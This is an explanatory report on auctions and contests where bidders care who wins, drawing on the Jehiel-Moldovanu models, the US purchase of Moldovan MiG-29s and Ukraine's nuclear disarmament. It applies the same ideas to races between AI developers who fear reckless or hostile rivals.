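# Racing to stop a feared rival: auctions, contests and AI races in which it matters who wins

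## What does it mean to care who wins?

An identity-dependent externality is a loss or gain to someone who does not win a prize, and its size depends on who does. In the simplest case, a bidder has little use for an object but dreads seeing one particular rival own it, and so may pay far more than the object is worth to them. In a race for a new technology, where competitors spend effort instead of money, one with the same fear may move faster and take more risks than the prize alone would justify. Economists worked out the idea in the 1990s for patents, company takeovers and arms sales. It is relevant to advanced AI because people who build or fund it sometimes justify hurrying by saying that somebody worse might get there first.

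The United States was close to that position in 1997. Moldova could not afford to maintain the fighter jets it had kept when the Soviet Union broke up, so it offered them for sale. RFE/RL (1997) reported that the Moldovan government told Washington that Iran was interested, and that the Pentagon bought 21 MiG-29s after secret negotiations. Defense Secretary William Cohen said the main reason was to keep the jets from Iran. The jets also had some use in themselves, because the Air Force planned to study them and find ways to counter them (Kozaryn, *U.S. Buys Moldovan MiG-29 Fighters*, 1997). But the United States already flew fighters of a comparable class.

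Officials disagreed about how much damage the jets would have done in Iranian hands. American officials described 14 of them as wired to deliver nuclear weapons, but Russia's defence minister disputed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Buys Moldovan Aircraft to Prevent Acquisition by Iran*. The price is also uncertain. Moldova's finance minister spoke of $40 million for the state budget, while RFE/RL also reported a parliamentarian's figure of $80 million, half of it in ammunition and equipment. Either way, Washington paid little, since a single MiG-29 could fetch up to $30 million at the time. We can infer from the price that the purchase was worth at least that much to Washington, but not how much it would have paid if Iran had pushed the price up.

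### Own value, harm and stake

An externality is an effect that one party's action has on another who has no part in the decision and gets no compensation for it. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. In this report, the action is acquiring something, and the effect on others depends on who acquires it.

Suppose firm A earns a profit of 100, and an inventor is about to sell a cost-saving patent to A or one of its two competitors, B and D. If A buys it, A's profit rises to 110. If B buys it, A's profit falls to 95. If D buys it, D undercuts A everywhere and A's profit falls to 60.

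*Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) measures all such changes from the situation in which nobody gets the object. A's *own value*, v, is its gain from holding the patent, here 10. The *harm*, a_ij, is the loss to participant j if participant i wins. A loses 5 if B wins, so a_BA is 5, and it loses 40 if D wins, so a_DA is 40. The order of the letters matters because harm need not be mutual, and D might lose very little if A got the patent.

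Now suppose A is sure that D will buy if A does not. A ends up with 10 − p if it buys at a price p and with −40 if it loses, so it prefers to buy at any price below 50. This 50 is A's *stake* against D, the sum of its own value (10) and the harm it avoids (40). Its stake against B is only 15.

| Who gets the patent if A does not | A's result if it does not buy | The most A will pay |
|---|---|---|
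| Nobody | 0 | 10 |
| B | −5 | 15 |
| D | −40 | 50 |

What the patent is worth to A therefore depends on what A expects to happen if it doesn't buy it, whereas in an ordinary auction a bidder already has a value when it works out how to bid. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) traces most of the odd results in the field to this difference. If A thought B and D equally likely to get the patent after A turned it down, A would pay at most 32.5, which is 10 plus the average of the two harms. Any news that made D look stronger would raise the figure.

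The dependence is clear in a sale where the price rises until one buyer is left. Narayan, Prebet and Vetta (2019), in *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions*, explain that a buyer in such a sale stays in as long as at least one remaining rival is someone it would pay the current price to beat. A therefore stays in against either rival up to 15, but above 15 it stays only while D is still bidding. If D drops out at 20, A drops out too, and B takes the patent if it is still bidding, even though A was willing to go to 50 a moment earlier.

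### A bigger prize, second place and spite

A differs from a firm that simply wants the patent very much, because the most A will pay depends on who its rival is. Another firm, E, values the patent at 50 and suffers no harm whoever wins. A and E would both pay up to 50 if D were the only rival, but if B took D's place, A would stop at 15 while E would still pay up to 50.

Winning at a price of 45 leaves E with a gain of 5 but A with a loss of 35, since A has paid 45 for something worth 10 to it. A is then worse off than if the thing had never been invented. If D would otherwise win, A would pay up to 40 to have the patent withdrawn from sale, while E would pay nothing.

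With only two participants, though, part of the difference disappears. A loser can lose to only one rival, so each side has a single stake, which an economist can treat as an ordinary value. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2011) makes this point for two-player auctions. Identity starts to affect the bidding when there is a third possible outcome, either because a third competitor could win or because it's possible that nobody will. The possibility that nobody wins is easy to overlook in a two-sided race. If A were confident that D would not get the patent even if A didn't win it, the most A would pay would fall from 50 to 10.

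A consolation prize for second place also differs from this kind of harm, because it depends on the loser's own rank rather than on who won. A silver medal makes losing less bad for the runner-up, but it is the same medal whoever takes the gold. If D wins, the firm that comes second suffers as much harm as the firm that comes last.

Spite, meaning pleasure in a rival's loss for its own sake, is harder to separate. A spiteful firm would enjoy watching D overpay, and would pay to keep the patent from D even if D could do nothing with it. A has neither wish. If D's ownership became harmless, A's stake against D would drop to 10. Jehiel and Moldovanu exclude bidders who care what others pay from their analysis, which removes one form that spite could take. But a harm of 40 could represent either lost sales or hatred of D, and nobody could tell which from A's bids. When a participant says that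 a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, the models take the size of the harm as given and don't address whether the participant has measured it honestly.

### From patents to races

Economists who studied patents had part of this idea before the 1990s. They knew that a firm might buy an invention to keep it from a competitor. But according to Jehiel and Moldovanu, most of that work either looked at two firms, an established one and a newcomer, or assumed that the harm to a firm depended on how many others held a licence and not on which ones. Jehiel and Moldovanu dropped both restrictions, and so did Funk (1996) in *Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*. Their models let each possible winner harm each loser by a different amount.

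Jehiel and Moldovanu took their motivating cases from business. In 1992 the French food group BSN was fighting the Agnelli family's group, the owner of Fiat, for control of the mineral water company Perrier. BSN then proposed a deal that would give Perrier to Nestlé, a powerful competitor of BSN. Jehiel and Moldovanu quote *The Economist*'s explanation that BSN's head "fears the Agnellis more than Nestle". This is the magazine's reading of his motives, but it fits what BSN did. A bidder who cared only about owning Perrier would have had no reason to prefer one of the other two as its owner.

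An older case is similar. In 1947 the chemical company Du Pont, facing a lawsuit over its alleged monopoly in cellophane, cancelled an expansion of its own capacity and licensed the process to Olin Industries, a relatively small firm. Du Pont wanted to show the court that it had competitors. It also seems to have wanted to keep out Dow Chemical, which would have been a far more dangerous competitor.

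Star players and performers are another example. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) observe in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* that the price of hiring one reflects the profit an employer would lose if a competitor hired them instead. The paper is mainly about how a seller can profit from such fears. The harm is negative if A would benefit from a friend's victory, and A will then pay less to win against that friend than it would if there were no other contenders.

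To predict what participants do when each one's best move depends on the others', economists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Suppose A and D alone submit sealed bids, the higher bidder pays its bid, and D's stake is 30. If A bids 30 and D bids just under 30, neither can improve, because A has a net loss of 20 from winning but would lose 40 if D won, and D would have to pay more than its stake to win. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that an auction of this kind always has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise, however the harms are distributed. With three or more bidders, there may be several such equilibria with different winners.

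An auction of this sort is an imperfect model of a race, because losing bidders keep their money, while losing runners have already spent their effort. Economists use the word *contest* for competition in which participants spend effort that they cannot get back, and Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists research and development, elections, military conflict and sport among the examples. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) defines the two versions that matter for what follows.

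In an *all-pay auction*, the participant who puts in the most effort is certain to win, and nobody gets their effort back. If A spends 30 and D spends 10, A wins and D still loses the 10. This model suits contests in which luck plays little part and a small lead is enough to win.

In a *lottery contest*, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With the same efforts of 30 and 10, A has a 75 per cent chance of winning and D has a 25 per cent chance, and again neither side gets its effort back. This model suits contests in which chance matters a lot, as it does in much research.

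The stake applies to both. Klose and Kovenock call it a participant's "reach", the most it would spend to win for certain rather than see a given rival win for certain. A's reach is 50 against D and 15 against B, so shifting ten percentage points of the chance of victory from D to A is worth 5 to A, while the same shift from B is worth 1.5. A's effort therefore depends on which rival it thinks it is overtaking.

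### Why an AI race fits, and two reasons to fear a rival

The assumption in these models that matters most for AI is that losers cannot protect themselves by staying out. As Jehiel and Moldovanu put it, no one can "escape to the moon". A firm that declines to bid for the patent still faces a competitor that has it. Similarly, a company that stops building advanced AI saves the cost of the race but is still affected by the system the winner builds and how the winner uses it, as is everyone who never raced.

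Other assumptions fit AI races less well. The auction models have one indivisible object and one winner, while several developers might build powerful systems within months of each other. Jehiel and Moldovanu also suppose that everyone knows everyone's values and harms, but an AI developer can only guess how dangerous a rival's success would be. Jehiel and colleagues take the harms as fixed, so a buyer cannot bind itself in advance to use the object gently. That last assumption matters a lot, because if D could credibly promise restraint, the harm A expects and A's reason to outrun D would shrink by the same amount.

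In an AI race, the harm can come from two sources. A developer may think its rival is reckless, meaning more likely to build a system that causes a disaster, or hostile, meaning that it would use a system that works as intended against others. Recklessness resembles the case of factory smoke, since the factory owner wishes the neighbours no ill. Washington's worry about Iran having MiG-29s was about hostility. A rival can have either trait without the other, as with a careless ally or a methodical enemy. In some models of AI races, the dislike of a rival's safe success is called enmity and is kept separate from the chance of disaster.

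How much a bidder should pay depends only on the total harm it expects if a rival wins, but whether that harm comes from the rival's recklessness or its hostility matters a great deal for the bidder's other choices, such as whether to share a safety technique. A disaster would usually hurt a reckless rival along with everyone else, so that rival has its own reason to accept help in avoiding one, and a leader who shares the technique with it reduces the harm. Sharing the technique with a hostile rival makes that rival more likely to succeed safely, which is the outcome the leader was racing to prevent.

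## How can a seller profit from buyers' fear of one another?

Firm A would pay up to 40 to have the patent withdrawn from sale, so an inventor who knows this can charge A for keeping the patent away from D, as well as offering the patent itself. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, by Jehiel and colleagues, works out the most a seller could collect in this way if it could choose any rules of sale. The paper finds that the seller can charge every buyer for avoiding the outcome that buyer fears most, including buyers who don't get the item, and that the seller sometimes earns the most by not selling at all.

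### The harm matrix and the three steps

The model has one seller, one indivisible object and any number of buyers. Each buyer places its own value on the object, and a matrix lists the harms, with a row for each possible winner and a column for each firm that might suffer.

Suppose A's figures are unchanged and B is in the same position. D values the patent at 30 and would lose 20 if either A or B got it. The table combines own values and harms, before any payments.

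| Who gets the patent | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −5 | −20 | −15 |
| B | −5 | +10 | −20 | −15 |
| D | −40 | −40 | +30 | −50 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D wants the patent most, yet a sale to D would do the three firms the most damage as a group.

The seller first announces rules that set who gets the object and who pays what for every combination of buyers that might take part. The buyers then decide simultaneously whether to take part. Finally, those who take part follow the rules, and the seller collects the payments and hands over the object or keeps it. The seller cannot take money from a buyer who refuses to take part, or force the object on them. But Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller always follows its own rules, even when it would later prefer not to.

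A buyer who refuses the seller's offer avoids paying but can still be harmed if a rival wins. The result of refusing therefore depends on what the seller does next, which the seller has already set out in the rules. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describes this as the feature that lets the seller exploit the buyers' "worst fears".

### Charging for the worst fear

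The inventor's best plan is to announce that if a single buyer refuses, the patent will go to whichever participant that buyer fears most. D gets it if A or B refuses, and A gets it if D refuses, though B would do just as well. The largest loss each buyer fears is then 40 for A and B, and 20 for D.

If all three take part, the inventor keeps the patent and charges each of them the most it could lose if a rival got it. A pays 40 to avoid losing 40, so it has no reason to refuse, and the inventor can lower the price by the smallest unit of money to give A a reason to accept. The payments total 40 + 40 + 20 = 100, whereas selling the patent to D for D's own value would bring in only 30.

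Jehiel and colleagues set the payments so that each firm does slightly better by taking part, whatever the others do. Taking part is then what game theorists call a *dominant strategy*, so the seller need not worry about what the buyers expect of one another. Suppose A expects B to stay away and D to turn up. The patent will go to D whether or not A takes part, because D is also the rival that B fears most, so the inventor charges A nothing and pays it the smallest unit of money for turning up. If both rivals stay away, A can have the patent for just under 10.

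Now suppose D's own value is 90 instead of 30. A sale to D would then leave the three firms 10 better off in total, since D gains 90 while A and B lose 80 between them. The inventor sells to D for D's full stake, 90 + 20 = 110. A and B pay nothing, because the sale they would have paid to prevent has gone ahead.

The inventor earns more by selling the patent than by keeping it when D's own value for it exceeds 80, the total harm that D does to the others. If that value were 70, D would pay 90, but the inventor could collect 100 by keeping the patent.

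For any number of buyers, the most the seller can collect is the sum of the worst fears, plus the gain from the best possible sale if there is one:

R = Σ wᵢ + max{0, maxᵢ (vᵢ − Σ aᵢⱼ)}

Here wᵢ is buyer i's worst fear, the largest harm that any rival could do to it. The term in round brackets is buyer i's own value minus the harm it would do to all the others. If this term is negative for every buyer, the seller keeps the object and collects only wᵢ from each buyer i.

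No other rules can bring in more, because every buyer is free to refuse, and the worst that can happen to a buyer who refuses is that its most feared rival wins. The harm it would suffer then is its worst-case harm. If nobody gets the object, each buyer will pay at most its worst-case harm. If one buyer gets it, the winner will pay at most its own value for the object plus its worst-case harm, and each loser will pay at most its worst-case harm minus the harm it suffers from the actual winner. Adding up these limits gives the formula.

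Economists would call the result efficient, since the object goes wherever it does the most good in total, or to nobody if every sale would do more harm than good. But all of the benefit goes to the seller. A ends up 40 worse off in both versions of the example, in one because it has paid 40 and in the other because D has the patent. All three firms would have been better off if the inventor had invented nothing.

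### Would the seller carry out the threat?

The inventor's income depends on the firms believing that it will follow its announced rules. Suppose that D's own value is again 30 and A refuses. Under the rules, D gets the patent and pays its stake of 50, while B pays nothing. But the inventor could abandon the rules and make a new deal with B and D, in which it keeps the patent and collects 60 by charging B 40 and D 20. Punishing A therefore costs the inventor 10. If A expects the inventor to abandon the rules instead, A can refuse and pay nothing.

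The threat against D is more believable because the inventor would lose nothing by carrying it out. If D refuses, the inventor sells to A for 15, which is the most it could get from A and B under any new rules.

Promises not to sell raise a similar problem. After collecting 100, the inventor still holds a patent that D would like to buy. A and B will not pay 40 each unless they trust the inventor not to sell it to D the next day. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that the seller's income depends on threats it may not want to carry out. They expect that a seller that couldn't bind itself would earn less, and that the object would more often end up in the wrong place.

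### Why a boycott falls apart

The firms could try to avoid these losses by all staying away. The inventor would then keep the patent and collect nothing, so each firm would end up at zero, saving A and B 40 each and D 20.

But once the firms have promised one another to stay away, each has a reason to break its promise, because a lone participant gets the patent for slightly less than the patent is worth to it. If D cheats, it comes out a little ahead and the other two lose 40 each. In the version that Jehiel and colleagues analyse, the cheat gains only the smallest unit of money. But a seller could make cheating more tempting by promising a lone buyer a much lower price, which would cost the seller nothing as long as all the buyers turned up.

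Buyers could sustain a boycott by paying one another. D gives up a patent worth 30 to it by staying away, but A and B together save 80, so they could easily compensate it. A and B would also have to make sure that neither of them was tempted to buy. Jehiel and colleagues show that buyers who can pay one another always have some agreement that leaves them better off than the seller's rules would, unless one buyer's own value is very large. But they also show that a seller who expects a particular agreement can design rules that tempt some of the buyers to break it. So whichever side can respond to the other's plan seems to have the advantage.

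Such payments may be hard to arrange. Firms that pay competitors to stay out of a sale risk prosecution under antitrust law. In the case of nuclear weapons, Jehiel and colleagues thought the United States and Russia would probably cooperate, but found it harder to imagine the United States paying possible buyers in the Middle East not to buy. Paying the seller is simpler. The United States did this when it bought Moldova's fighter jets.

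### When the seller has to guess

So far the seller has known each buyer's own value and how much harm each buyer would do to each of the others. In the second half of the 1996 paper, only the buyer itself knows its own value and the harm it would do, which is the same for every other buyer. The seller knows only how likely the possible values and harms are.

Asking buyers how dangerous they are doesn't help the seller. Buyers don't bear the harm they cause, so that harm doesn't affect what they will pay, and if the seller favoured harmless buyers, every buyer would claim to be harmless. Jehiel and colleagues prove that under the seller's best rules, a buyer's chance of getting the object cannot depend on the harm it reports, so the seller has to rely on the average harm. The seller can learn how much each buyer values the object, but only by letting buyers with high values keep some of their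 gain.

Suppose there are two buyers. Each has an own value for the item, and each would suffer some harm if the other won it. Every value and every harm is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average harm is 0.5. The seller does best by selling to the buyer with the higher own value, but only if that value is above 0.75. Without the harm, the threshold would be 0.5.

Under this rule, the seller can wrongly keep the object or wrongly sell it. Suppose the keener buyer has an own value of 0.7 and would do the other buyer 0.1 of harm. A sale would leave the two buyers 0.6 better off in total, but the seller keeps the object. If the own value is 0.8 and the harm is 0.95, the seller sells, although the harm exceeds the benefit. In an ordinary auction with private values, a seller trying to maximise its income makes only the first mistake.

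The seller can still profit from fear when it has to guess. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the object pays 0.375. The seller expects to collect about 1.11 in total, which is more than the object could be worth to either buyer. If the harms were zero, it would expect about 0.42.

Often the frightened party has the private information. Washington presumably knew better than Moldova how much it minded Iran having MiG-29s. *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999) studies this case, in which each buyer privately knows its own value for the item and the harm it would suffer if each possible rival won.

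A seller who charges buyers for their fear gives them a reason to understate it. The seller also has to choose its threats without knowing whom each buyer fears most, and the same threat will frighten some buyers more than others. The 1999 paper shows that the seller needs to consider only one "critical" kind of buyer. According to Kodritsch, this is roughly the buyer with the least to fear and the least use for the object. If the terms are good enough for that buyer to take part, they are good enough for every other kind. A more frightened buyer may then pay less than its fear would justify.

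The sequel has no general formula like the one from 1996. Its clearest results are for cases where the buyers are alike in advance and each can bid only a single number. If the seller must sell to somebody, it earns the most from a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With two buyers, a second-price auction is still best even if the seller can set a minimum price.

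### Destroying the object

The 1996 model assumes that an object does no harm while the seller keeps it. This suits an inventor who leaves a patent unused, but a government that keeps its missiles may alarm its neighbours as much as one that buys them. Lu (2006), in *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, allows for harm between the seller and the buyers and finds that the seller may do best to destroy an unsold object.

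In *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design* (Lu, 2006), the seller works out a value for each possible holder of the object, including itself, and adjusts it for harm to the others and for the buyers' private information. If none of the adjusted values is positive, the seller destroys the object.

Irreversibly destroying an invention also makes the inventor's promise not to sell it believable, because the inventor can't sell it to D later. Jehiel and colleagues mention Ukraine's destruction of its weapons as an example of a seller that could bind itself.

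Lu also finds that the seller can threaten to destroy the object if buyers refuse to take part. This threat would not work in the patent example, because A would welcome the patent's destruction. It could work against a buyer who benefits when someone else holds the object, such as a small country that relies on an ally's missiles for protection but would rather not help pay for them.

### Did Ukraine sell its restraint?

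Jehiel and colleagues began their paper with Ukraine, which had a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal on its territory, including 176 intercontinental missiles, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The United States and Russia had no use for these ageing weapons but feared they would spread. Several countries, some in the Middle East, were interested in buying nuclear material or complete weapons. Ukraine agreed to disarm and received large payments.

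The paper takes its figures for those payments from reports of the time. The first American payment was $175 million, under a programme for dismantling Soviet weapons. In 1994 Ukraine got $350 million in economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling and an extra $200 million from President Clinton, which made it the fourth-largest recipient of American aid. Russia also cancelled Ukrainian debts that Jehiel and colleagues put at around $900 million. Ukraine was asking for $3 billion in all.

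Whether this is a case in which the seller keeps the object and charges everyone who fears a sale depends on how Ukraine obtained the money. Historians have since learned much more about that. The fullest account is Mariana Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022). Three specialists assess the book, and Budjeryn replies, in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025).

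Ukraine would have needed to possess the weapons to threaten to hand them over. Budjeryn had written that Moscow still controlled the central warhead stores, but accepted a correction from Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, that Ukrainian forces had run them since 1992. Ukraine could not launch the missiles, because only Russia's president had the means to authorise it. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared a spoken code with the general in charge of the missiles, who was not to obey an order from Moscow without it. A seller needs only custody of a warhead, so Ukraine's inability to launch the missiles does not rule out the threat in the model.

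A bigger problem is that Ukraine does not seem to have made that threat. Pifer and colleagues mention American concern that the weapons might fall into the wrong hands, but describe no Ukrainian offer to sell them to a third country. Ukraine bargained over when and on what terms it would give the weapons up. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have only one nuclear successor, so it objected to Ukraine keeping the weapons regardless of whether anyone else wanted them. In the 1996 model, the seller threatens to sell the object to a feared buyer, and keeping it is harmless. Lu's version, in which buyers can also fear the seller keeping the object, is closer to what happened.

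Even the threat to keep the weapons was weak. In July 1990, before independence, Ukraine's parliament had declared that the country intended to become non-nuclear. In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn told Giacomo (2022) that the Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and that the country's leaders wanted to cut their military ties with Moscow. She found that very few people in politics wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent.

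Keeping the weapons would also have been expensive and of little use. The long-range missiles could fly 10,000 kilometres or more and were poorly suited to deterring a neighbour. Ukraine could not produce the material for replacement warheads. Jehiel and colleagues themselves quote an estimate of more than $5 billion a year for maintaining a working arsenal, more than the total Ukraine was asking for. A seller facing that bill has a strong reason to disarm even if nobody pays it to.

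Historians disagree about how far Ukraine meant to profit from other countries' fears. Polina Sinovets, a specialist in the 2025 discussion, interviewed Kravchuk in 2016 and believes he was interested in a Ukrainian deterrent when he halted the transfer of short-range weapons to Russia in early 1992. Robin Möser, another specialist in the discussion, reads Budjeryn's book as an account of a government "exploiting U.S. proliferation fears" for its own ends. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, *Inheriting the Bomb*, the president and the Defence Ministry also claimed ownership of the weapons to obtain money and security guarantees.

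There is some evidence that holding out worked. UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace* reports that in April 1993, 162 Ukrainian politicians set out 13 conditions for approving a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The United States offered more money the following month. Pifer asked a former senior official whether Ukraine's government and parliament had been playing good cop and bad cop, and the official avoided the question.

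Budjeryn rejects the idea that Ukraine was haggling. She told Giacomo that the country had very little leverage and wanted a fair deal, including recognition that the weapons were its own to give up. The terms of the agreement mostly support her. In January 1994 Russia promised Ukraine reactor fuel to compensate it for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States promised to help pay for dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine could reasonably have asked for both even if nobody had been afraid. The economic aid looks more like a payment for restraint, but it may have had other purposes too, since Ukraine was a new country in a deep economic crisis.

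The reactions of the countries that paid also suggest that Ukraine could have extracted more. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* describes the 1994 agreement as a success for all three governments. A seller using the 1996 rules would have left Washington and Moscow no better off than if their worst fear had come true, so they would have had little reason to see the agreement as a success.

The model therefore explains quite well why two powers paid to remove weapons they did not want. It explains poorly how Ukraine got them to pay, because Ukraine's threat was different from the one in the model and Ukraine had limited power to carry it out.

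The form of payment also differed from the model, in which buyers pay in money. Ukraine particularly wanted a security guarantee, but in December 1994 it received only assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, with no stated penalty for breaking them. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia broke its promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. By then Ukraine had given up the weapons and whatever leverage they had given it over the three countries.

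People at the AI company OpenAI may once have discussed a plan closer to the sale in the model. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested making money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", but former employees support it.

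If the company had gone ahead, each government would have bid partly out of fear that another would win. But unlike the seller of a warhead, the seller of an AI system can keep a copy. A government that paid to keep the system from a rival would have had to trust the company not to sell it to that rival later.

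## Who pays to block a dangerous bidder in an ordinary auction?

Most sellers cannot threaten each buyer with the outcome it fears most. They hold an ordinary auction, in which the highest bidder gets the object and the losers pay nothing. If several bidders fear the same rival, whoever outbids that rival also protects the others, who pay nothing. Each may therefore hold back in the hope that another will pay, and the feared bidder sometimes wins.

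The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price one. If nobody cares who else wins, bidders in a second-price auction can do no better than to bid exactly what the object is worth to them. This rule doesn't help firm A, because what winning is worth to it depends on which rival would otherwise win.

### One auction with two outcomes

Suppose A's figures are the same as before, and D is now in the same position. A and D each have an own value of 10, and each would lose 40 if the other won and 5 if B won. B also has an own value of 10, and would lose 20 if A or D won.

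| Who gets the patent | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −20 | −40 | −50 |
| B | −5 | +10 | −5 | 0 |
| D | −40 | −20 | +10 | −50 |

In one equilibrium, A and D each expect the other to win if they don't. Both bid about 50, which B won't match because its stake is only 30. Whichever of A and D wins pays 50 for something worth 10 to it and ends up 40 worse off. The other also ends up 40 worse off.

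In another equilibrium, A and D both expect B to win. Neither will pay more than 15 to prevent that, so B gets the patent for slightly more than 15, and A and D lose only 5 each. The firms and the rules are the same in both cases, and everyone's expectations turn out to be correct. Jehiel and Moldovanu use an example of this form to show that the harms alone do not determine who wins. Without externalities, the bidder who values the patent most would win in every equilibrium.

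The expensive outcome differs from the "winner's curse", in which a bidder overpays because it has overestimated what the object is worth. A bidder can avoid that curse by bidding more cautiously. Here, A knows exactly what it is buying, and if it bid less, D would win the patent.

Economists disagree about how hard such auctions are to predict. Narayan and colleagues think the natural prediction for sealed first-price bids is that bidders will offer the prices at which they would drop out of a rising-price sale. In this example, B would drop out at 30 and A and D would continue to 50, which is the expensive outcome. But the proof behind this prediction, by Paes Leme and colleagues, rules out only bids above the drop-out prices. The cheap outcome has lower bids, so it remains possible.

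### Leaving the blocking to somebody else

Now suppose that A and B both fear D, who will bid up to 30. The item itself is worth 10 to A and 10 to B. Each would lose 40 if D won, but neither minds if the other wins. Blocking D means paying 30 for something worth 10, a net cost of 20. For simplicity, suppose that each either blocks or holds back, and that blocking costs 20 whether or not the other also blocks.

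| | B blocks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A blocks** | A −20, B −20 | A −20, B 0 |
| **A holds back** | A 0, B −20 | A −40, B −40 |

Blocking is worthwhile for A if B holds back, but wastes 20 if B also blocks. In two equilibria, one firm always blocks and the other never does. Each firm would rather hold back while the other blocks, and nothing in the auction determines which firm will block.

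There is also an equilibrium in which A and B each decide at random whether to block. A is willing to do this only if blocking and holding back cost it the same on average. Blocking costs A 20, and holding back costs it 40 times the probability that B also holds back, so the two are equal when that probability is one half. The same applies to B, so each blocks half the time and D wins a quarter of the time. A and B each lose 20 on average, or 40 together, which is twice what they would lose if one of them reliably blocked.

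Assuming a fixed cost exaggerates the problem in an auction, because a blocker that loses to another blocker pays nothing. If a coin toss decides which blocker wins and pays when both bid just over 30, each blocks two-thirds of the time and D wins one time in nine. A fixed cost fits a race better, because neither blocker would get its effort back.

Adding more frightened bidders makes D more likely to win. With the fixed cost, D wins about 35 per cent of the time against three of them and nearly half the time against a very large number. Each bidder relies more on the others to stop D, and this more than offsets the extra potential blockers.

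The bidder with the most to lose may block less often. If D's victory would cost B 80 instead of 40, B will risk not blocking only if A blocks at least three-quarters of the time, while A will take the same risk if B blocks at least half the time. Ju and Yoo (2021), in *Entry Deterrence and Free Riding in License Auctions*, find this pattern among established firms facing a newcomer. But it depends on the firms randomising. There is also an equilibrium in which B always blocks and A never does, because everyone expects B to step in when it has more to lose.

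Free-riding also affects which inventions reach the market. Jehiel and Moldovanu analyse three firms that make the same product, where a patent would lower only the least efficient firm's costs. Suppose the market price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and making each unit costs two of the firms 10 and the third 35. A patent that cuts the third firm's unit cost to 25 would raise its profit by 112.5 and lower each competitor's by 137.5. Either competitor would therefore outbid it and leave the patent unused, but each would prefer the other to pay. If one of them does, customers lose the lower price the patent would have brought.

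If the patent cut the third firm's cost to 20, that firm would gain about 211 and each competitor would lose about 202. The third firm would now win, even though its competitors would lose about 403 between them, because in an ordinary auction it only has to outbid each competitor separately.

The two frightened firms, A and B, could agree to share the cost, but Jehiel and Moldovanu find that such agreements are usually unstable. If A and B pay the seller not to sell, all three buyers could do better if A and B instead paid D a smaller sum to stay away. But a firm that is paying D could do better still by offering the seller slightly less than it pays D for a promise not to sell.

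A Japanese consortium, Germany's Siemens and the Anglo-French company GEC-Alsthom bid for a contract to build high-speed trains between Seoul and Pusan. The European companies feared that winning would help the Japanese develop a better train than theirs. The French and German governments urged Siemens and GEC-Alsthom to bid together, but both refused. Their refusal fits the theory, though each may have thought it could win alone.

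A seller can unintentionally remove the temptation to free-ride by auctioning more than one licence. *License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2004) shows that auctioning more licences need not make a market more competitive. If there are two licences and a newcomer wants one, two established firms can keep it out by buying one each. Neither can rely on the other to block the newcomer alone, because the newcomer would take the remaining licence. But if one firm expects the other to let a newcomer in anyway, it may see no point in buying a licence itself.

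### Staying away to change who wins

In an auction without externalities, staying away has the same effect as making a losing bid. But when bidders fear one another, a bidder's known absence can change how the others bid, and so who wins. A bidder can therefore gain by staying away even if it would have won by taking part, which is called *strategic non-participation*.

Suppose A, B and D each have an own value of 10 for the prize. A would again lose 5 if B won and 40 if D won. D would lose 20 if A won but only 2 if B won. B would lose 4 if D won and nothing if A won. If all three bid, D will pay up to 30 to stop A, which is its own value of 10 plus the 20 it would lose. A outbids D, paying at least 30 for a prize it values at 10, and ends up at least 20 worse off.

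D was bidding so high mainly because A was there. If A stays away, D would pay only 12 to beat B, and B would pay 14 to beat D, so B wins. A then loses 5 instead of at least 20.

A can also avoid the expensive equilibrium in the first example by staying away. B then outbids D, and A loses 5 instead of 40. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the expensive race cannot be an equilibrium if all three firms first decide publicly whether to enter. The only remaining equilibrium is the cheap one, with a price of about 15.

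A bidder that expects to lose can also benefit from staying away. Its presence may scare a rival into making the winning bid. If it stays away, the rival has less reason to bid high, and a third bidder can win, one that the absent bidder fears less than the rival. Jehiel and Moldovanu apply this reasoning to the fight over Perrier. On their account, BSN expected to lose to the Agnellis and withdrew by selling its minority holding in Perrier to Nestlé. But the sale also gave Nestlé more shares, so its success may not have depended on the Agnellis becoming less afraid.

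When A and B fear the same rival, each has a reason to leave first. If B knows that A is absent, it will pay up to 50 to beat D, so it certainly blocks D. A then pays nothing and suffers no harm. But B can make the same calculation, and if both stay away, D gets the object without competition. The two firms therefore have the same conflict as before, but now over whether to take part in the auction.

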